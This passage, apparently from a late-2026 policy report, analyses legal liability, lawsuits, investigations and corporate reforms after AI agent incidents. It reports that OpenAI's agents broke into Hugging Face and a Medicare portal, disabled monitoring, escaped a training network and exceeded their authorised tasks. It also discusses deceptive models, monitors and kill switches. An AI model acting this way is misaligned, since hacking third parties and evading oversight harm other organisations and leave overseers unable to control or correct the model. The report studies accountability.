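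The admission seems to have played a small role. The decision mentions it in the history of the dispute, but the finding of negligence rests on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal also refused to give Air Canada credit for a C$200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, because Moffatt hadn't accepted the coupon.

Moffatt lost only money, but the rule against recovering purely financial loss has an exception for people who reasonably rely on information given carelessly. That exception fits a chatbot that gives bad advice much better than an agent that deletes files.

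This decision is a limited guide to other cases. As Business Law Today points out, a tribunal decided it, not a court. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but failed to produce them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether they protected the airline. A software seller with a competent lawyer would produce its contract, so a case against one would probably raise that question.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

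California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The bill's author called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

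The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, which seems accurate. The claimant still has to prove negligence or some other claim. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else for part of it.

Under AB 316, OpenAI couldn't defend itself in a California court by arguing that its models had attacked Hugging Face on their own. It could still argue that nobody at the company had reason to expect such an attack, though the evidence from May and June would count against that argument. Cursor could also argue that PocketOS was partly at fault for how it stored its token, so AB 316 doesn't stop companies from blaming each other's mistakes.

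### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies through each member state's laws to products marketed from 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even if they took reasonable care. A claimant who can show that an agent was defective therefore doesn't need an admission of fault. A statement like Sottiaux's, that deleting users' files was "not how we want the system to behave", could still help show a defect.

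The directive also covers the destruction of data, and a manufacturer can't limit its liability under these rules by contract. If a future coding agent deleted a private user's family photos in France, the user could claim for the loss even if the terms of service capped liability.

But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't help a business like PocketOS or the hypothetical customer left to bear $147,600. It also probably wouldn't cover an internal model that a company tests in the United States and never releases in Europe. Models on the market before 9 December generally stay under the old rules, which date from 1985 and left it unclear whether software was a product.

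The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped businesses as well as individuals, especially those without access to a developer's records. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that lawmakers were unlikely to agree on it. A European business that loses data because of an agent's failure must still rely on its contract and national law.

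## Lawsuits and official investigations since July 2026

A legal nonprofit and the state of California have sued OpenAI over the July breach, though Hugging Face hasn't. Both suits were filed in San Francisco Superior Court, and neither appeared to have a ruling by early December 2026. Federal, state and Australian officials have also opened investigations.

### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI's company and its foundation on 29 September over the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", wasn't taking action (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This seems to be the first public case over whether an AI developer is liable for harm done by its rogue systems (Constantin,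 *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

LASST used California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that are unlawful or unfair. LASST argues that OpenAI acted unlawfully because it broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. It also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by making other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

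The computer crime argument has the same intent problem as federal hacking law. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but LASST still has to show that somebody at the company knew. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something you strongly suspect. OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on 7 July gives some support to the claim of willful blindness. However, its staff had investigated the alerts and patched the flaws they found, which suggests they weren't trying to avoid knowing. The unfairness argument looks more promising, since it depends less on what anyone at OpenAI knew.

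LASST must also show standing, meaning that it has enough of a stake to sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. This claim to standing is plausible, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' group that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit itself doesn't count. LASST's argument has a weakness, since briefing people about dangerous technology seems to be much of what the group is for, and its loss is tiny compared with Hugging Face's. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 doesn't apply, because the law covers AI alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and the agents attacked someone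 else.

LASST is asking for its legal fees and an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't give private plaintiffs. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes the injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. But the computer crime law already forbids that conduct, and OpenAI could say it has never knowingly done it. An injunction requiring OpenAI to keep particular monitoring switched on during tests would probably be more useful.

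OpenAI called the breach "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

### California's suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the state's own case on 16 November. It also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, but its main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. Bonta adds a claim of public nuisance, which traditionally covers harms such as factory fumes that endanger or disturb a whole neighbourhood. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

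An attorney general has standing to enforce these laws for the public without showing that the state lost anything. It is harder for Bonta to show that the testing endangered the community and not just one company, but he can point to many incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that an official with legal powers can learn more than OpenAI chooses to publish.

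Bonta complained that OpenAI answered his September subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is partly true, since Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations. But the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests doesn't depend on what happened at other labs.

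California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away profits from the risky practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 incidents counts: 80 × $2,500 = $200,000
- If each of one million people who saw a misleading statement counts: 1,000,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 billion

The first figure would be negligible for OpenAI. Both figures are only illustrations, but courts sometimes count violations in ways that produce large totals. In a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each communication separately, and Johnson & Johnson's penalty came to about $302 million. The profits may be harder to calculate, because OpenAI was testing an internal model that it wasn't selling.

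### OpenAI's reports as evidence

Both complaints use OpenAI's own publications against it. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation, and quoted an OpenAI blog post in which one agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had disabled its monitoring, and a November report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

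The plaintiffs had few alternatives to OpenAI's own statements. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nearly everything known about the breach comes from OpenAI's report, METR's report, a Hugging Face blog post and a conference talk by OpenAI staff. METR's report is harder to use in court than OpenAI's statements because METR isn't a party to the lawsuit. To use it, LASST would probably need testimony from METR's researchers or the original transcripts.

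OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files before Hugging Face told the company about the attack, although they hadn't yet connected them to the attack. Bonta's complaint simplifies this by saying that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI could reasonably complain that the plaintiffs are using its candour against it. Barring plaintiffs from using what a company published would let companies protect themselves by publishing everything damaging first. Subpoenas are a better solution, because they also reach companies that keep quiet. Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. An investigator could subpoena those researchers and question them under oath about managers' decisions, which METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover.

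### How a broken promise becomes deception

No American law specifically required OpenAI to keep its monitoring software running during ExploitGym. But if a company tells the public that it takes a precaution but doesn't take it, a regulator can charge it with deception. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended to hack anyone, which is the biggest difficulty in LASST's case.

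Under federal consumer protection law, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to prove that the company meant to mislead them. California's test is similar, and the state doesn't have to show that any customer relied on the statement.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. OpenAI has since disclosed that it had not turned on its software for reading agents' reasoning during the cybersecurity tests. If he can produce a clear statement that OpenAI was monitoring these tests at the time, this could be his strongest evidence. The evidence would be weaker if the statement only expressed a general aspiration, such as a commitment to safety, or described plans that OpenAI later failed to carry out. OpenAI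 might also argue that ordinary users don't choose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

Florida has used deception law as well. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the state's claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous advice. Like the suits brought by eight other states, Florida's mostly concerns harm to chatbot users rather than agent failures.

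OpenAI has also made a more specific promise to California. When it restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with Bonta that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, so he doesn't seem to have sued separately for breach of that agreement.

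Laws against deception give a company's apologies some legal force. OpenAI has said, for example, that its current monitoring would have caught the agent that entered the Medicare portal. If that were untrue, a regulator could treat the statement as a new deception, whether or not the original breach was illegal. But a company can reduce this risk by promising less or by making promises too vague to check.

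### What the investigators can do

Republican officials acted before Bonta did. In early August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role, 15 state attorneys general told it to preserve all material about the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Lena Park reported on the news site Forkast that all 15 are Republicans, including the attorneys general of Alabama, Montana and Florida. A court can punish a company that destroys evidence after receiving a letter like this, but the letter doesn't force the company to answer questions.

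| Who is investigating | What it can compel | What it can impose | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | Orders to change practices, but rarely a fine for a first deception | Announced its inquiry on 30 September |
| Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley | Documents and witnesses, by subpoena | No fines or orders to compensate | Inquiry open in November |
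| California attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Penalties and orders, through a court | Sued on 16 November |
| Alabama attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Penalties and orders, through a court | Announced a subpoena on 21 August |
| Montana attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Penalties and orders, through a court | Inquiry open in November |
| Florida attorney general | Evidence, through its existing lawsuit | Penalties and orders, through a court | Asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September |
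| Australian government | Evidence, through police if it suspects a crime | Criminal punishment, through a court | Still considering in October whether OpenAI broke the law |

The FTC's inquiry is the broadest, covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs. An FTC official told Reuters that the agency planned to demand information and compel testimony from executives, including at METR (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC probably included METR as a source of evidence, since METR builds tests for AI models and doesn't sell models itself. METR also saw OpenAI material that it couldn't publish, and a confidentiality agreement generally doesn't override a federal demand.

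The FTC announced its inquiry the day after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump has called fears about AI a hoax but has also said the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The FTC usually responds to deception first with an order, and a company that later breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. An early FTC case might therefore end without a fine but expose the company to penalties if a later failure violates the order.

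Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has made the most drastic request, asking a judge to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight while the June lawsuit continues. The suit also seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A judge may hesitate to halt so much of a company's work before trial, especially in a case that began with chatbot advice.

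In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced his subpoena and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight." That goes too far, since OpenAI's staff did respond to alerts in June and July, though badly.

Australian prosecutors would struggle to bring a criminal case. The country's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access restricted data without authorisation, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Data counts as restricted only if an access control protects it. The Medicare portal's entry point apparently needed no password, so OpenAI could also dispute that the data was restricted. An Australian decision not to prosecute might therefore reflect a gap in the law more than a willingness to forgive OpenAI.

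### Impunity or slow law

By early December 2026, none of these proceedings appeared to have produced a payment, a penalty or a court order against a company over an agent incident. The closest case is the March injunction against Perplexity, but its agent hadn't escaped the company's control.

A critic could call this impunity. OpenAI has admitted that it should have responded earlier to warnings about its agents, but it hasn't had to pay anyone. Among these proceedings, only the FTC's inquiry clearly covers Anthropic. Officials have shown even less interest in the customers who lost data to coding agents. No regulator seems to have taken up Lemkin's case or Crane's, although both men got their data back.

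But a few months is very little time for a court case. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh in 2016 and didn't win a judgment until 2020. Even Moffatt's small claim against Air Canada took more than a year to resolve. By comparison, officials have moved quickly against OpenAI. Alabama announced its subpoena a month after OpenAI disclosed its role, and California sued 118 days after the disclosure. These actions suggest that officials did not intend to let an apology settle the matter.

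So it is too early to tell from the absence of penalties whether OpenAI will escape them. Compensation is a bigger problem, because neither San Francisco suit asks OpenAI to pay the organisations its agents broke into. If California won everything it asked for, OpenAI might pay a large penalty and have to change its testing under court supervision, but the penalty would go to the government. Hugging Face would still have to bring its own claim, and under California's computer crime law it has three years from discovering the attack to do so.

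## What companies changed afterwards and who checks

The last of the five tests is whether an outsider has checked that the company made the change it promised. It helps to ask first whether the change is specific enough that people would notice if the company abandoned it, and whether the company had to give anything up to make it. Nobody can check a vague promise, and one that requires no sacrifice may be little more than publicity.

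Customers can check some product changes. Anyone who builds an app on Replit, for example, can see whether the development and production databases are now separate. Most of OpenAI's changes since July are to its internal training and testing of models, which customers cannot inspect.

| Change at OpenAI | Is it specific? | Did it cost much? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, announced 18 August | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
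| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
| No live internet in frontier training | Yes | Yes, in engineering work and delays | Only if an agent escapes and someone notices |
| Halting model output within 35 seconds | Yes | Unclear | Not without OpenAI's help |
| Safety cases | Not yet | Some delay | Only if OpenAI shares them |
| Reviews before wider use | Partly | Some delay | No |
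| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Yes | The decision, but not the reasons |

### The two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other jobs couldn't restart until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

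The Hugging Face breach was only one reason for the pause. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its own safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI might have paused even without the breach, so the pause is weaker evidence that the company learned from it.

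OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It put a number on one of the costs, estimating that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing it monitors, which makes a large difference:

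- If it monitors a tenth: 10% × 20% = 2% of the total
- If it monitors half: 50% × 20% = 10% of the total

The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

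OpenAI reacted much more strongly to the September agent than it had in July, when it resumed its cybersecurity tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. It stopped far more work even though the September agent seems to have done far less damage, which is good evidence that the company had changed how it treats warnings.

Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI has paused training, so they mostly have to rely on what the company says. A false claim would be risky, though, because many employees would know it was false and a regulator could treat it as deception.

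### How the new monitoring performed

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads" before the breach. Those workloads didn't include ExploitGym, a hacking test, and leaving it out is hard to justify even without hindsight.

The August rules extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Under this rule, staff would probably have had to stop the ExploitGym test on 27 June.

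The September escape was an early test of these rules. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that, by OpenAI's account, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents' attack until a week after it ended.

Stopping the agent went less well. OpenAI took two and a half hours to halt the job. If this alert was one of the most serious kind, the limit was 30 minutes. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

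### The 35-second halt and offline training

OpenAI now has a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and stops the output even if the system itself goes down.

The promise is specific, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job. A faster switch would have made no difference in June, when staff chose to let the test run. OpenAI also says that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This could help more, because it doesn't depend on staff making the right decision. An auditor could test both claims by triggering a few alerts without warning and timing the response.

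Keeping frontier training off the live internet is the change that best addresses the Medicare breach, because an agent working from a stored copy of a website has much less opportunity to break into the original. OpenAI also had its strongest models try to escape the new environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and that OpenAI strengthened its defences before resuming training. The company deserves some credit for publishing this, since it makes the environment look less secure than a simple promise of "offline training" would.

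But the restriction covers only the research stage. When OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. At that point, the company relies less on containment and more on monitoring and the model behaving well.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the model and its safeguards.

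OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued on 28 September that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But the paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and offered only early guidelines, so outsiders can't yet tell whether a company has failed to write a proper one.

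OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind when the agent escaped on 20 September. By OpenAI's account, it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but monitoring did catch the escape. This supports the use of safety cases, since writing down assumptions makes it easier to see which part of a plan failed. It also shows why somebody independent should read the safety case before training starts, because OpenAI's staff were wrong about their own network.

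The readers are mostly internal. A Safety Advisory Group inside the company can examine decisions at each stage, and a Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them. In Bovens's terms, the committee could be a real forum for OpenAI's managers if it can question and overrule them. It isn't a forum for Hugging Face or Services Australia, because neither can ask it anything. OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models before public release, but the July and September escapes happened long before that stage.

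### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

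This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's reforms have affected its business. Customers and rivals could see that the model didn't appear, and OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from it. The failing was also closely related to what went wrong in the Medicare breach.

OpenAI may have been protecting itself. A model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and releasing one just after apologising to Australia for an agent that did the same would have been reckless. Self-interest doesn't make the decision less valuable, since rules work best when they coincide with a company's interests. But it is unclear whether OpenAI would also hold back a more valuable model that failed its tests less badly. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

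### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models and has let METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, review several of these reports. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026) agreed that "low" was the best guess for the risk. METR reached this view mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

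A company could quote the first part of that review as an endorsement, but that would be misleading. If a model is safe mostly because of what it can't do, its safety gives less reassurance about more capable successors.

METR had access to material that the public can't read. In March, METR (2026) explained that Anthropic had given it a non-public version of an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For the October review, METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR's judgement. That is still far better than having only Anthropic's account, which looked more reassuring because it left the examples out.

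METR had already criticised Anthropic in the spring, when it reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR (2026) then said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. To its credit, Anthropic kept sharing confidential material with METR after this criticism.

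These reviews are more independent than anything OpenAI has reported about its new controls. But they examine an argument about catastrophic risk, not what Anthropic did after its own agents' break-ins. METR also can't order Anthropic to fix its monitoring or delay a model. Its influence depends on Anthropic caring about its opinion and continuing to give it access.

### OpenAI's three dismissed researchers

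Outside reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. By 2 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with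 other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both accounts and noted that OpenAI gave no further details of what they had done.

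OpenAI may have a good case. Companies have to protect passwords, unreleased research and details of security weaknesses, and safety researchers can mishandle these like anyone else. OpenAI may also be unable to describe the breach without revealing the information it wants to protect. But the public can't tell whether the three employees broke an important rule or a technical one, or whether others who did the same kept their jobs.

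The dismissals could damage internal reporting even if OpenAI was right. Dent (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the researchers warned of a "chilling" effect on staff. An employee who reads that a colleague lost his job over conversations with METR will probably say less the next time METR visits, particularly if the limits on what staff can say aren't clear. Investigators would then learn less from any investigation like METR's in August.

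The timing was also unfortunate, because *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had reported on 16 September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This is a good policy, since some of OpenAI's worst mistakes before July came from warnings that never reached the right people, but it will work only if employees believe it is safe to use. OpenAI could help by publishing what its staff may tell outside investigators and by letting someone independent review the three cases in confidence.

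### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord is "morally binding", so a company faces no penalty under it for breaking its word. An organisation like Services Australia therefore could not enforce even a promise about agent incidents made under the accord.

The FTC went ahead with its inquiry despite the accord, so the American government hasn't yet treated the signatures as a reason to leave the companies alone.

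Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". However, The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

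Without a deadline in the Paris Call, OpenAI's late email to Services Australia might not have broken it. Letting each company interpret the word "serious" for itself causes a similar problem, as OpenAI's own disclosure threshold did in the AIHW case. OpenAI's separate promise to notify further Australian agencies promptly is a little stronger because it specifies whom OpenAI should notify.

### The case for and against voluntary promises

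The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. OpenAI announced new monitoring rules four weeks after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack. No legislature could have passed a law in that time, and a law that required a particular safeguard might have been out of date by September. Companies also know their own systems better than officials do, and can test a control before it becomes compulsory.

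Voluntary promises can miss important risks. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised at the White House to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The largest incidents of 2026 happened before that stage, so a company could have kept the promise while its agents broke into Hugging Face.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post in which OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI proposed requiring every lab to show adequate safeguards before its models pass certain levels of ability, but did not specify the levels. It has also said it will work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

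OpenAI's point about competition is right, and it is a reason not to rely on voluntary standards for long. If pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage, so does keeping a voluntary promise that a rival has dropped. OpenAI seems to accept this, since its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements and support independent assessments. The request is partly self-interested, because OpenAI has already paid for controls that such rules might force on its competitors. The rules would still be an improvement if they gave an outside body the right to inspect those controls without an invitation, including at OpenAI.

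## How software and cybersecurity companies answer for failures

Software companies were losing customers' data long before they used AI agents. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a website where programmers store and share code, accidentally wiped the main database server late at night while trying to clear a spare one. GitLab lost about six hours of data, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, and discovered that its backups hadn't been working. The company wrote that "losing production data is unacceptable", let the public watch the recovery live, and published a long account of the causes ten days later without naming the engineer.

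Replit responded to Lemkin in much the same way eight years later. AI companies that apologise, explain the failure and fix it may be following an old custom rather than setting a precedent, though the custom may be a poor one.

### What a blameless postmortem is for

GitLab's account was a postmortem, a written review of a failure. The practice is central to site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping large online services running. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of its handbook on the subject, gives these common reasons to write one:

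- users notice an outage, or slow service, beyond a set threshold
- any data is lost
- an on-call engineer has to step in, for example by undoing a release
- the problem takes too long to fix
- the monitoring fails, so that a person has to discover the problem

Google wants teams to agree on the criteria for writing a postmortem before an incident occurs. This is sensible, since a team that chooses them afterwards can easily persuade itself that its failure was too small to write up. OpenAI had reason under these criteria to write a postmortem on 5 July 2026, when responders found that agents had taken over its package store. If reviewers had asked every team what it had seen, they might have found the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach.

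Medrano Llama (2022) reproduced Google's sample postmortem, about an invented search engine for Shakespeare's works that fails for 66 minutes after somebody discovers a new sonnet. The postmortem lists the impact, root causes, timeline and lessons, including where the engineers were lucky. Each repair has a named owner, and most have a number in the team's bug tracker, so colleagues can check whether the work has been done. The sample's status is "Complete, action items in progress", meaning that the postmortem is finished but some repairs are not.

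In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. Engineers who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, and the company will then fix the wrong thing. Firing the GitLab engineer would have left the next one with the same confusing servers and broken backups. Google also claims, in a later chapter on the subject, that blameless reviews make systems more reliable. That is plausible, but the evidence it offers is its own experience.

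A postmortem doesn't establish whether a company owes its customers anything. The sample postmortem records 1.21 billion lost queries and no lost revenue for Google, but doesn't record what the outage cost anyone else. Cloud companies usually handle compensation through a separate contract, which may give customers a percentage off their next bill if the service was down for too long. A company that responds to a demand for compensation by promising a postmortem, as some sellers of coding agents have come close to doing, hasn't said whether it will pay.

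The blameless method also works less well when a senior manager made the mistake. "The process allowed testing to resume" is a suitable description if a junior engineer followed the process, but less so if an executive designed the process and had been told about its flaws. Engineers need protection from punishment because they often can't change the system they work in, but executives can.

### The legal deadlines

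Companies choose whether and when to write postmortems, but several laws set deadlines for reporting some of the same failures to regulators or investors. The main European laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, and NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important services. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires companies to disclose serious cyber incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will add another reporting duty.

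| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use the personal data | Learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, to the regulator |
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | Learning of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
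| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file reports with the SEC | Deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning important to investors | Four business days, in public |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Critical infrastructure organisations that the final rule covers | Reasonably believing that a serious incident has happened, or paying a ransom | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom |

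European rules allow a company's first report to be incomplete. Under GDPR, a company can send information in stages, and the first report under NIS2 is little more than a warning. Under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability. Regulators can punish late reporting even when the company was the victim of a crime. In 2021, the Dutch privacy regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a data theft 22 days late.

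OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia, nearly ten times the 72 hours that European law allows. The comparison is a bit unfair, partly because the breach happened in Australia and apparently involved no individual's records. It is also unfair because breach-reporting laws generally put the duty on the organisation that held the data or ran the service, not on whoever broke in. Legislators assumed that the intruder would be a criminal who had no intention of reporting anything. That assumption doesn't hold for a developer that discovers its own agent in somebody else's server, and the developer is often the only party that knows about the breach.

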